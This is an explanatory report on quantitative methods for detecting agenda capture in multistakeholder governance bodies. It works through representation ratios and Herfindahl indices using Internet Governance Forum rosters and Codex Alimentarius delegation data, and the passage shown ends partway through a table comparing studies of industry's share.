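# Quantitative methods for detecting agenda capture in multistakeholder technology governance bodies

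## Agendas, capture and the records that governance bodies keep

Multistakeholder bodies are organisations or processes in which governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics all take part in discussion or rule-making. They produce many of the rules for the Internet and a growing share of those for artificial intelligence. A body's agenda is the set of issues and options it takes up, as opposed to those it drops or never considers. Critics often say that one interest, usually large firms, decides what goes on the agenda. To test this claim quantitatively, analysts start with records the bodies already keep, such as attendance lists, speaker programmes, consultation responses, successive drafts and accounts. They count who appears in these records and compare the result with what they would expect if no single interest were in control. The calculations are mostly easy,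 but it is harder to decide what the results are evidence of.

The multistakeholder form is easiest to understand by comparison with the older multilateral one, in which only governments have a formal role in decisions. The body now called the International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and has let private companies join since 1871, but governments still make the decisions. By contrast, *Influencing the Internet* (Férdeline, 2022), a report for the US non-profit National Democratic Institute, describes how engineers and the private owners of networks set the Internet's norms first and states came in later. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments accepted that the Internet's management should fully involve the private sector and civil society as well as themselves.

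Three bodies recur in the literature. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages domain names and network addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for how computers exchange data. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN conference that discusses public policy but makes no binding decisions.

### Who sets an agenda

Before a body can adopt a text, people have to propose the topic, select it from among the proposals, write a first draft, chair the discussion and fund the work. An interested party that controls one of these steps can shape the result even when others control the rest.

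Governance bodies usually let anyone make proposals, at least formally. Anyone can register for the IGF free of charge or join an IETF working group. Taking part mostly requires time, plus money for travel and fees. In 2022 the IETF charged $875 for in-person attendance at a meeting and $330 for remote attendance. Férdeline notes that companies pay their people to take part, while civil society participants are mostly volunteers.

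Fewer people control selection. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group sets the agenda for the IGF's annual conference and for its work between conferences. In 2022 it had 40 members, 13 from governments and nine each from civil society, the private sector and the technical community. At the IETF, volunteers called area directors charter and disband working groups. There were 14 area directors in January 2022, and the IETF's guide for newcomers calls them "somewhat godlike creatures". A topic that no area director will sponsor has little chance of becoming an IETF standard.

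Whoever writes the first draft also sets the options that everyone else then amends. Stephanie Perrin, a veteran of the Canadian civil service, told Férdeline that ten years at the OECD had taught her to spot when someone had written the final report before the delegates arrived.

The chair's power depends on each body's customs. IETF groups hum instead of voting, and the chair treats a silent participant as unconvinced. In intergovernmental organisations, the chair presumes consensus unless somebody formally objects, so silence counts as assent. Several of the 25 specialists Férdeline interviewed said that chairs in Internet governance tend to share a worldview and to steer conclusions towards it.

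Funders can openly gain a role in selecting the agenda. The country that hosts the IGF covers most of that year's cost and then holds a seat on the advisory group for three years.

### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. The Chicago economist George Stigler, who formalised it in 1971, said that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that Stigler's successors have diagnosed capture far too readily. They define it as the process or result by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore set out a model of the public interest that evidence or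 argument could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Agenda capture extends this idea to bodies whose main product is a programme, a standard or a recommendation. It is a lasting condition in which one interest decides what a body takes up, drops or drafts, at the expense of the body's public mandate. The mandate is used here as a proxy for the public interest. Carpenter suggests a similar approach for US agencies in an essay for ProMarket, the Stigler Center's online magazine, where he proposes judging policy against the intent of the statutes that Congress passed. Multistakeholder bodies have bylaws or terms of reference instead of such statutes, and these can be vague. Férdeline reports that some participants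 liken defining the global public interest to "trying to boil the ocean", and that some in civil society think the vagueness suits everyone who wants to pass off a private interest as a public one. A vague mandate also leaves analysts considerable discretion in deciding whether capture has occurred.

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to show how a plausible story of capture can fall short of proof. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but it establishes only that one interested observer expected them to. Evidence about who benefits is also weak. Carpenter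 and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. The closest they come to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they find the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the agency's shift in their favour elusive.

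Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. They call capture corrosive when firms make rules laxer instead of using them to keep competitors out. A company that wants a standard to leave out some hazard, or a topic kept off a programme, is seeking something corrosive in this sense.

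### Over-representation, influence, lobbying and expertise

A group is over-represented when its share of seats or speaking slots exceeds its share of the analyst's comparison population. By Férdeline's count, businesses held 58 per cent of ICANN's leadership positions in January 2022 and civil society held 12 per cent. Mallory Knodel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Férdeline that firms often spend time in technical forums because they are the ones who notice and solve some of the Internet's problems.

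An actor has influence over a governance body if the body would have acted differently without that actor. A firm can have influence without holding a seat, for example by supplying a draft, and it can hold a third of the seats without changing anything. Influence is also ordinary, since an engineer who talks a working group out of a bad idea has exercised it. It is capture only if one interest has lasting influence and uses it against the body's mandate.

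Lobbying is an attempt to influence decisions, and it may fail. In the United States much of it happens in public, because federal agencies must invite written comments on proposed rules and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court. Using citation counts to measure influence would therefore badly overestimate it.

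Expertise is the hardest to separate from capture, because a body that writes technical rules should listen to people who know the technology. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, lists the innocent explanations for a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes. The agency may be representing a legitimate constituency, it may have good reason to weight some firms' features more heavily, or the public's interest and the industry's may coincide. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article on technology regulation, argues that fast innovation, firms' superior information and concentrated resources, all present in AI, make capture more likely.

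Tran and colleagues tested a version of the expertise question. They assembled 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI, sorted the commenters into six types by affiliation, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Holding length constant, business comments cited less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if firms dominated by burying officials in technical material. Citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge, though, since a company can describe its own system without citing anything. Dockets also contain only what people chose to put in writing, so the result is evidence against capture through public comments but not through meetings or phone calls, and Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion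 to public comments "alone".

### Issues that nobody raises

All of this assumes that there is a decision to study. In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists argued about who ran their cities. In a book on New Haven, Robert Dahl proposed roughly measuring a person's power by counting how often they start a policy over opposition, veto someone else's, or start one that nobody opposes. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied in *Two Faces of Power* that people also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public view. The better they do this, the fewer decisions there are to count.

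Bachrach and Baratz's best example comes from Dahl's material. A citizens' commission in New Haven neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had virtually no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it equally possible that the commission was so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. A transcript in which a large company never objects to anything can be read in the same two ways.

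A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined the phenomenon in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. A nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, the accepted rules of the game, power relations among groups and the instruments of force, singly or together, effectively stop grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They illustrated it with an example from a study of a small town called Springdale. Its school administrators had real complaints, and nobody had ever ruled against them, but they kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote.

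The definition of a nondecision excludes delay. ICANN's community has argued for more than twenty years over Whois, the directory of who has registered each domain name. Because Whois is on the agenda, Bachrach and Baratz would call the failure to resolve it deciding not to decide. A complaint about domain names that never reached a working group would be a nondecision.

They anticipated the objection that nobody can observe something that did not happen, and answered that the grievance is observable, as are the rules and habits that suppress it. For an analyst, this means looking outside the body's minutes, for instance at rejected proposals, complaints in other forums, or interviews with people who stayed away. A Tunisian activist told Férdeline that North Africans may hold back from criticising a powerful actor in an on-the-record meeting, for fear of repercussions. In that case, publishing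 the transcript helps suppress the issue, even though the institution can offer it as proof of openness.

Counting vetoes can also overstate a group's influence. In 2020, after civil society groups protested, ICANN refused to let the Internet Society, a non-profit, sell the registry of .ORG addresses to a private equity company for $1.1 billion. By Dahl's test, this clearly counts as a win for civil society. But Dorothy Gordon, who chaired a UNESCO programme on access to information, told Férdeline that the campaigners had only preserved a status quo that was not very good.

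Carpenter and Moss require intent to call something capture, and they accept missing some cases because they consider false alarms the more common error. Bachrach and Baratz, by contrast, held that the people who dominate a community may be unaware of it, since nobody has ever seriously challenged them. If they are right, a firm can keep an issue off an agenda for years without trying to, and a search for deliberate action would find nothing. The definition of agenda capture does not mention intent, so it covers both deliberate and unintended bias. An analyst who finds a skewed agenda still has to say which the evidence supports, because the remedies differ. Conflict-of-interest rules, for example, do little about unintended bias.

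### Records and what they can reveal

Each type of record that analysts use covers only some steps in agenda-setting. In the table below, a roster is a list of people who attended or spoke at a meeting or held a seat on a committee.

| Record | Step it bears on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance roster | Who was in a position to propose or object | Whether they spoke, and whether anyone listened |
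| Roster of committee members and chairs | Who selects topics and who chairs | How the members argued or voted |
| Speaker roster | The result of selection | The proposals that the selectors turned down |
| Proposals and consultation submissions | Who proposes | Private approaches, and issues that nobody dared to submit |
| Transcripts and mailing lists | How the chair runs a discussion, and who objects | Corridor talk and fearful silence |
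| Successive drafts | What the drafters added or dropped | Who asked for the change |
| Author lists | Who holds the pen | Staff and consultants without a byline |
| Accounts | Who pays | Understandings that donors never put in writing |

Attendance lists are the easiest records to obtain but the least informative. At the IGF, as Férdeline points out, participation means registering for a badge. Combined records are more informative. Comparing proposals with the final speaker roster gives an idea of how the selectors chose, and comparing submissions with successive drafts can reveal whose wording was adopted. Where many people belong to several committees at once, researchers can also use the rosters to map networks of shared affiliation.

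Company funding can determine which meetings have a written record. Google has funded live transcription of the IGF advisory group's calls since at least 2018, and AT&T's chief Internet lobbyist paid for ICANN's earliest transcripts out of her own budget. This funding is no reason to doubt the transcripts' accuracy.

Analysts change the records again when they clean them. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 because their attachments were shorter than two pages. Individuals had sent 8,327 of the removed comments. This filter is sensible for a study of cited evidence, but treating the 2,664 comments they kept as representative of who responds to the US government on AI would greatly understate the general public's share.

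Affiliation coding, which assigns each person or organisation to a category such as industry, government or civil society, can change a result just as much. ICANN reports the technical community separately from business, and it held 23 per cent of the leadership positions in Férdeline's count. Many of the organisations in that category are companies, including Comcast, NBCUniversal and Verizon. Counting the whole technical community as business would raise the business share from 58 to 81 per cent, and the true figure lies somewhere between.

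### Share, representation ratio and Herfindahl index

Three formulas cover most of the analysis of any roster. In an invented example, a conference has 20 speaking slots. Company A has six, company B has four, and ten non-company organisations have one each. Companies make up 25 per cent of the registered participants.

A group's share is its slots divided by all slots. Here the companies have 10 of 20, or 50 per cent.

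The representation ratio is a group's share of seats or slots divided by its share of the baseline population, which is the composition one would expect without capture. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation. With registered participants as the baseline, the companies' ratio is 50 ÷ 25 = 2.0, so they speak twice as often as they would under proportional representation. The other organisations' ratio is 50 ÷ 75, or about 0.67.

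The Herfindahl index measures concentration. Economists use it for markets, and it is the sum of the squared shares of all the organisations:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

| Organisation | Slots | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Company B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Ten others, one slot each | 10 | 0.05 each | 0.0025 each, 0.0250 together |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.1550 |

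The index is 0.155. Analysts call its inverse, about 6.5, the effective number of organisations. Twelve organisations spoke, but the slots were as concentrated as if six or seven had shared them equally. The index would be 0.083 if all twelve had equal shares and 1 if a single organisation had every slot.

The ratio and the index measure different things. If ten separate companies had one slot each in place of A and B, the companies' share would still be 50 per cent and their ratio still 2.0, but the index would fall to 0.05 and the effective number would rise to 20. That difference would matter to a critic worried about a couple of very large companies, but not to one worried about industry in general. If, in the original case, A and B turned out to have the same parent company, the index would rise to 0.275 and the effective number would fall to 3.6.

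The ratio's maximum depends on the baseline, which complicates comparisons between bodies. With a baseline of 25 per cent, the ratio cannot exceed 4, since no group can have more than all the slots. Where companies are 60 per cent of participants, the maximum is about 1.7, so a committee made up entirely of company staff would score lower there than the half-company programme in the example. A different baseline, such as the companies' share of submitted proposals, would produce a different ratio from the same roster. A significance test is needed to judge whether 10 slots out of 20 is more than chance would explain.

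An analyst must apply the same coding rules to the numerator and the denominator. If one of the ten other organisations is a trade association whose members include A and B, and the analyst counts it with the companies, the companies' share of slots rises to 55 per cent. The analyst must also count the association's staff with the companies in the list of registered participants before dividing the share of slots by the share of participants.

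All three formulas work equally well on submissions, authored documents or money, but the results depend on the unit counted and the total used. A firm that files ten short responses and one that files a single long response look very different if the unit is the document, but much the same if it is the page. A donor can provide a small share of total income but nearly all of one programme's budget.

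## The Internet Governance Forum: attendance lists and speaker rosters

The IGF has published the names and employers of its on-site participants for most of its meetings since the first in 2006. Researchers have used these lists to work out who attends, how often and on whose behalf. They have done far less research on who speaks or who picks the speakers, although the published programmes contain most of the data needed.

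The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in 2003 and 2005, and it ran on temporary mandates for two decades. At the end of the UN's 20-year review of the summit, the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Member states adopted the document by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. They also asked the IGF to report every year on its efforts to attract more governments and other participants, especially from developing countries and under-represented groups. Participation figures will therefore matter more.

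### From proposal to programme

The UN Secretary-General appoints the Multistakeholder Advisory Group from all stakeholder groups (IGF, 2025). The IGF published the group's procedure for selecting workshops for the 2026 meeting in Nairobi, from 14 to 18 December. Outside organisers propose the workshops, and advisory-group members may not submit any.

The secretariat first discards proposals that fail minimum conditions, such as having at least three provisionally confirmed speakers and at least two speakers whose gender differs from that of the rest. Under the IGF's guidelines for evaluators, the secretariat then randomly assigns advisory-group members to teams, each covering one or more subthemes. Members grade every proposal on its topic, content, policy questions, diversity, and plan for engaging people on site and online. The proposal's score is the mean of their grades. Finally, the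 whole group meets to balance the programme. Members may keep a proposal with a middling score because it covers a neglected topic, and ask the organisers to revise it.

Averaging makes it hard for any one member to push a proposal through, but balancing leaves more room for discretion. Organisers submitted 400 proposals in 2025. The IGF's *Workshop Proposals* (2025) listed 41 that the advisory group had selected and 23 that it might merge or waitlist. The final list had 51 workshops, so at least ten, about a fifth, came from outside the first selection.

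The annual theme narrows the range of proposals before anyone submits one. The 2026 theme concerns artificial intelligence and the future of the Internet, and evaluators grade proposals on their relevance to it. Organisers with unrelated concerns may not apply.

### Cleaning the attendance lists

In raw attendance lists, participants abbreviate, translate or misspell their employer's name, and some give two employers. The lists also include translators, captioners and venue staff, and omit anyone who refused to have their name published.

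*Who Do You Think We Are?* (Tjahja, Shahin and Meyer, 2022), by three researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is the most thorough attempt to clean the lists. The researchers took the on-site lists from 2006 to 2019, gave each organisation a single name, merged departments into their parent organisations and separated multiple affiliations. This left 18,968 people from 7,326 organisations. A draft conference paper on the same data, *Who do you think you are?* (Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin, 2021), puts total attendances at 26,935. The researchers left out online participants because the records did not cover every year and might have included people who registered but never joined.

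Matching errors bias the results in predictable ways. If researchers fail to see that two spellings belong to the same person, they count one returning participant as two newcomers. If they merge two people who share a name, those two people look like one regular participant who changed jobs. Someone who allowed their name to be published only from their third meeting onwards also looks like a newcomer.

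By this count, about 60 per cent of participants each year were new. Tjahja and colleagues report that 10,000 people attended only once, but their totals imply at least 11,000. If only 10,000 had come once, the other 8,968 would have made at least two visits each, or 17,936 in total, but the lists record only 16,935 remaining visits. Only three people attended every meeting up to 2019.

The researchers tested the complaint that the IGF is a closed circle of established figures and concluded that it is not. This is good evidence about attendance, but the returning 40 per cent could still hold most of the speaking slots.

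### Categories that participants choose for themselves

Participants pick their own stakeholder group when they register, but the options have changed repeatedly. In 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2011 they could choose only government, intergovernmental organisation or "other". In 2011, 1,632 of 1,897 participants chose "other". In 2007 and 2009 academics and engineers shared one category. Differences in the raw category counts between years would therefore largely reflect changes to the registration form.

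People from the same organisation also register under different stakeholder groups. Staff of GIZ, the German development agency, registered under five: private sector, technical community, civil society, government and intergovernmental organisation. ICANN staff registered under three. Tjahja and colleagues instead assigned each organisation a category and applied it to everyone from it, allowing hybrids where one label did not fit. The Internet Society, for example, counts as both civil society and technical community. The researchers' choices are debatable. For instance, they coded GIZ as civil society, although the German state owns it.

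Comparing the registration labels with the recoded ones suggests which categories analysts can trust. Of the people who registered as government, 98.5 per cent kept that label after recoding, compared with 74.4 per cent for intergovernmental organisations, 73.0 per cent for civil society, 56.6 per cent for the private sector and 35.8 per cent for the technical community.

The technical community matters most for claims of capture because critics suspect that some of its members represent companies, as is partly true in ICANN's leadership. This is true of only a small share at the IGF, where the researchers reclassified 8.2 per cent of the group's self-declared members as private sector and another 4.8 per cent as a hybrid of technical community and private sector. They reclassified far more, 25.5 per cent, as civil society, largely because the forms had grouped academics with engineers.

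After recoding, purely private-sector organisations accounted for about 12 per cent of attendances from 2006 to 2019, or about 17 per cent if hybrid organisations are included. Civil society accounted for about a third and governments for just under a quarter, so companies do not dominate the IGF on attendance alone.

Researchers can also use the cleaned lists to follow people who change category. Tjahja and colleagues found that 67 people moved from civil society to the private sector, the largest flow out of civil society. Another 56 moved to civil society from government, and 45 from the technical community. Between governments and intergovernmental organisations, 23 people moved in each direction. These are small numbers among nearly 19,000 people, and the draft paper describes the traffic between groups as roughly balanced. But the method detects a move only if the person attends again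 afterwards. If a company hires a campaigner who then stops attending, the lists show only that the campaigner did not return.

Another 1,095 people gave more than one affiliation, though the form let them choose only one stakeholder group. A consultant who works for a company and sits on a charity's board can be listed under either the private sector or civil society.

### Inside civil society

Analysts usually compare industry with civil society, so it matters who belongs to civil society. In *What is civil society and who represents civil society at the IGF?*, Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021) began with 14,079 registrations under civil society or the broader categories that had included it. They removed people without an organisation and repeat entries for the same organisation, which left 4,632 organisations. Two coders then looked up how each organisation described itself, usually on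 its website.

The coders excluded 1,802 of the 4,632 organisations, or 38.9 per cent. Of these, 621 were private companies, 183 government bodies, 165 technical organisations and 44 intergovernmental ones. The coders could not identify the other 789, because they found no trace of the organisation, its website was gone, or security software flagged the site as malicious. That left 2,830 confirmed civil society organisations, or 61 per cent. If every unidentified organisation were a genuine civil society organisation, the share would be 78 per cent.

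The researchers sorted these 2,830 by purpose. Some have several, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Purpose | Share of organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building knowledge or skills | 75.9% | Universities, news media |
| Advocacy on a particular problem | 22.1% | Free Software Foundation Europe |
| Coordinating or funding others | 14.6% | Internet Society chapters, grant-making foundations |
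| Representing a group of users | 8.2% | Associations of women, young people or disabled people |

Academic institutions and the press made up half of the total. This may make a large civil society share weaker evidence against capture, because some university departments may depend on industry for grants, and the researchers did not trace funding. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations campaign on a problem, although many people picture campaign groups when they hear that civil society is the IGF's largest group.

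The distribution by country is just as uneven. Organisations came from 155 countries, but six countries supplied 39 per cent of them. The United States alone had 294, as many as the 95 least-represented countries combined. The coders assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, which overstates some countries' share. The Bahrain Center for Human Rights counts as Danish, for example, and many Europe-wide initiatives count as Belgian.

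### Missing and conflicting records

*Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021), a study by the Cape Town policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, set out to examine the nature and extent of participation in the IGF from 2006 to 2020 and what keeps people away. The IGF secretariat cooperated, but the researchers had to scale the project down because they could not get access to the UN Department of Safety and Security's records of who physically registered at the venue. They worked instead from the secretariat's registration data and the IGF's annual reports, which disagree with each other, most sharply for 2010 and 2014.

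These gaps can produce false findings. In the secretariat's data, the share of participants from the least developed countries peaked at 13 per cent in 2014. But that was only 83 people, which implies a total of about 640. That is implausibly few for a meeting that usually attracted well over a thousand. In 2009, 179 people from these countries made up only 8 per cent. The 2014 peak probably reflects missing records for everyone else, and the researchers advise checking it.

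The private sector's share peaked at 30 per cent in 2011, but this figure is similarly doubtful. According to Tjahja and colleagues, the 2011 form had no private-sector option. The secretariat may have assigned the category afterwards or used another record, but until someone explains how the figure was produced, it is poor evidence of a surge in corporate attendance.

The broad trends are more reliable. Total participation rose from about 1,600 in 2006 to almost 3,700 in 2019. Women's share rose from 30 to 42 per cent, and the share from the least developed countries stayed at about 5 per cent from 2015. Host location had little effect on total attendance but a clear effect on who attended. For example, Latin Americans were more numerous in Brazil and Mexico, and western Europeans in Geneva, Paris and Berlin. Comparisons between years have to allow for this.

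Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses also studied the IGF's work between annual meetings, using four of its mailing lists. Current or former IGF staff, including consultants and interns, sent 46.55 per cent of the messages. Most subscribers were passive or barely active. Staff send out meeting details and reminders, so their share of messages overstates their share of the substantive discussion, and the researchers did not analyse content. Even so, the result suggests that analysts studying who drives this work should consider the secretariat as well as companies and governments.

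Under a draft timeline for the Nairobi meeting (IGF, 2026), participants would register through the UN's accreditation system, with a live public list of participants. That could make future counts easier, but the list would show who registered rather than who attended.

### Attendance, speaking, organising and selecting

The four most obvious measures of presence at the IGF reflect different kinds of access. Anyone with the time and travel money can attend, but speakers usually need an invitation from a session's organisers. Organising a session requires a proposal that passes evaluation. Members of the advisory group have a say over other people's proposals.

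The IGF (2025) gives two different sets of participant shares for 2025 on the same web page, one in the text and one in a chart, without explaining the difference. The latest breakdown of advisory-group seats cited here is Férdeline's for 2022.

| Group | Participants, 2025 (text / chart) | Workshop proposals, 2025 | Advisory-group seats, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 34% / 32% | 52% | 9 of 40 |
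| Government | 35% / 27% | 5% | 13 of 40 |
| Private sector | 14% / 19% | 6% | 9 of 40 |
| Technical community | 10% / 15% | 28% | 9 of 40 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6% / 6% | 9% | none |

Relative to its share of participants, the private sector has a representation ratio of 0.3 to 0.4 for workshop proposals and 1.2 to 1.6 for advisory-group seats. Either a critic or a defender of the IGF could therefore find accurate figures to support their case. Because a formula gives three groups equal numbers of advisory-group seats, the private sector's ratio for seats mostly reflects how few company staff attend.

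The IGF reported 8,833 registrations, 3,435 people on site and over 6,000 online. The on-site and online figures add up to more than 9,435, so together they must count some people twice or include people who never registered. Thirty-six per cent of participants said they were attending their first IGF, well below the 60 per cent that Tjahja and colleagues found for earlier years. Asking people avoids counting returning participants as new when their names go unmatched, which may explain part of the gap, but the audience may also have changed.

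### Building a speaker roster

No published study appears to have counted IGF speakers by sector or employer. The closest is a study of gender diversity in workshops from 2012 to 2015 by the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses cite it as a good example of the analysis they could not do. A wider count could use the IGF's online schedule for 2025, which has a page for each speaker with their name, employer, job title, country and sessions.

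An analyst would first record one row per speaker per session, with the speaker's role and the session type. The analyst would next merge names and employers by the rules Tjahja and colleagues applied to the attendance lists, and code the employers with the same codebook. The analyst can then calculate each group's share of slots, its representation ratio, and a Herfindahl index by employer.

A schedule lists who was due to speak, so the analyst should check it against the transcripts. One executive of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, appears in the 2025 schedule for two sessions that started at 11:30 on the same morning, and she may have spoken in both, one or neither. Counting words in the transcripts would also distinguish a keynote from a two-minute remark.

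Each session type needs a separate count because different people select the sessions. The 2025 programme had 52 workshops and 54 open forums, and the open-forum organisers included public bodies such as UNESCO and Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority. Pooling the two types would hide how rarely governments propose workshops. The analyst would also have to determine how many sessions there were, since the IGF reports 262 but the types it lists add up to 232.

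The IGF has also published the records needed to study how it selects sessions. It released the open-forum proposals it received in 2025 with the name of each organising body, so anyone can calculate acceptance rates. For 2026, it released the proposals for workshops and the other session types as well, before choosing among them, according to *IGF 2026 makes submitted session proposals public* (2026), a notice from the civil society project CADE.

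A single year may be too small a sample to detect favouritism. In 2025, private-sector organisers submitted about 24 of the 400 workshop proposals. If the advisory group had ignored who the organisers were, it would have selected about three private-sector proposals among its 51 workshops. It would have selected six or more about 7 per cent of the time and seven or more about 2 per cent. Companies would therefore need more than double their expected number before an analyst could reasonably rule out chance.

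### Skewed rosters without capture

Suppose companies hold 25 per cent of the speaking slots on this roster but supply only 14 per cent of participants, a ratio of about 1.8. The IGF's rules could explain the difference. Evaluators reward panels that mix stakeholder groups, so organisers look for company speakers, and few are available. If every panel had one speaker from each of four groups, each group would get a quarter of the slots, whatever its attendance. That equal share would therefore be a fairer baseline for speakers, with attendance as a secondary comparison.

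Concentration within a stakeholder group is harder to explain by diversity rules, which give organisers a reason to invite companies but not to keep inviting the same one. If a few employers held most of the private-sector slots year after year, under different hosts, the pattern would deserve investigation. It could still have a benign explanation, such as few firms being willing to pay for staff to travel to a meeting that makes no decisions.

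The IGF takes no binding decisions, which also limits what capture could achieve there. A company that dominated the programme could gain attention, contacts and some control over how others frame a problem, but it could not write rules. The stakes may rise somewhat, since the UN General Assembly has called on UN bodies to take the IGF's outcomes into account in their own work. The most direct test for capture would be to code the 2026 proposals by subject as well as by organiser and compare the topics that the advisory group accepted with those it rejected. If the secretariat also released the evaluators' grades, researchers could check whether proposals critical of large companies were accepted less often than others with the same grade.

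## Codex Alimentarius: industry members of government delegations

Company employees register for the IGF under their company's name, but at the Codex Alimentarius Commission they may attend as members of a government delegation. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up Codex in 1963 to write international food standards that protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in trade. Governments choose their own delegates, and many include company staff. Each committee's meeting report ends with a list of participants and their institutions, so researchers can count the industry employees who are officially classed as government delegates.

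Codex standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements have used them as benchmarks since 1995, and a country with stricter rules risks a trade complaint. In *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021) traced what happened when Thailand proposed to restrict the marketing of formula milk. Exporting countries intervened 21 times in WTO bodies over 20 months, nearly always to question the proposal's scientific basis or its conformity with Codex. The law that Thailand then passed allowed advertising of products for young children. This suggests that the complaints worked, though domestic pressure could also explain the outcome.

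Codex has 188 member countries, plus the European Union. Each delegation has one vote, but the chair seeks consensus first and calls a vote only if that fails. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Observers* page lists 246 organisations that may attend and put forward their views without voting. A company can therefore take part through a national delegation, a trade association with observer status, or both.

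### The food-labelling committee

Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, studied the committee that wrote guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels, such as traffic lights and "high in sugar" warnings. They coded the participants in its five meetings between 2016 and 2023, sorting member-state delegates into health ministries, other ministries, the food industry, civil society and a group for everyone else, including academics and embassy staff. They counted consumer groups that represented manufacturers as industry. They divided observers into intergovernmental organisations, industry NGOs and civil society NGOs.

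*The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied a similar scheme to the nutrition committee. The committee was revising the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children aged six months to three years.

| Member-state delegates, average per meeting | Labelling, 2016–2023 | Nutrition, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
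| Non-health ministries | 128 (59.8%) | 82.4 (37.2%) |
| Health ministries | 29 (13.5%) | 48.4 (21.9%) |
| Food industry | 34.4 (16.1%) | 63.2 (28.5%) |
| Civil society | 2 (0.9%) | 2.4 (1.1%) |
| Other | 20.2 (9.4%) | 25 (11.3%) |

Industry delegates outnumbered civil society delegates by 17 to one in the first committee and 26 to one in the second. The large share of non-health ministries is harder to interpret because the category includes food and drug standards bodies, whose staff may work on consumer safety, as well as agriculture and trade ministries. Fair trade is also half of Codex's mandate, so the presence of trade officials is not evidence that the body has departed from that mandate.

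The labelling study gives two figures for industry's share of observers. The abstract gives 84.2 per cent, with civil society at 12.2 per cent, while the body of the paper gives 63.1 per cent, with intergovernmental organisations at 27.8 per cent and civil society at 9.1 per cent. Excluding intergovernmental organisations from the second set would raise industry's share to 87.4 per cent and civil society's to 12.6 per cent, so the abstract may be describing something close to industry's share of non-governmental observers. Industry has by far the largest share either way, but 84 per cent may overstate its share of all observers by about 20 points.

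High-income countries sent 47.9 per cent of delegations, an average of 29 out of about 61 per meeting. Because richer countries also send larger delegations, their share of attendees must have been higher. Low-income countries made up 14.3 per cent of the world's countries in 2016 but sent only three of the 53 delegations at that year's meeting, a representation ratio of 0.4.

Trends over time are less certain. The 2021 meeting took place online, and attendance rose by about half in most categories. Boatwright and colleagues report that industry's presence in delegations then fell by about 150 per cent in 2023, but a count of people cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. If they meant that the earlier figure was 150 per cent higher than the later one, the fall was 60 per cent. Either way, the change may reflect the return of travel costs more than a loss of interest.

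### One committee, many denominators

Three teams have counted industry participants on the nutrition committee. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022), the third of these studies, covered all 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019. The results differ widely because the teams calculated industry's share from different totals.

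| What the share counts | Industry share | Period | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-state delegates | 28.5% | 2015–2019 | Boatwright and colleagues, 2021 |
| Observers | 70.8% | 2015–2019 | Boatwright and colleagues, 2021 |
| Everyone present | over 40% | 2019 | Russ and colleagues |
| Everyone present | 42% | 2009–2019 | Silva and colleagues |
| Observer organisations | 59.7% (40 of 67) | 2009–2019 | Silva and colleagues |
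| Regular delegations that ever included industry | 81% (30 of 37) | 2009–2019 | Silva and colleagues |

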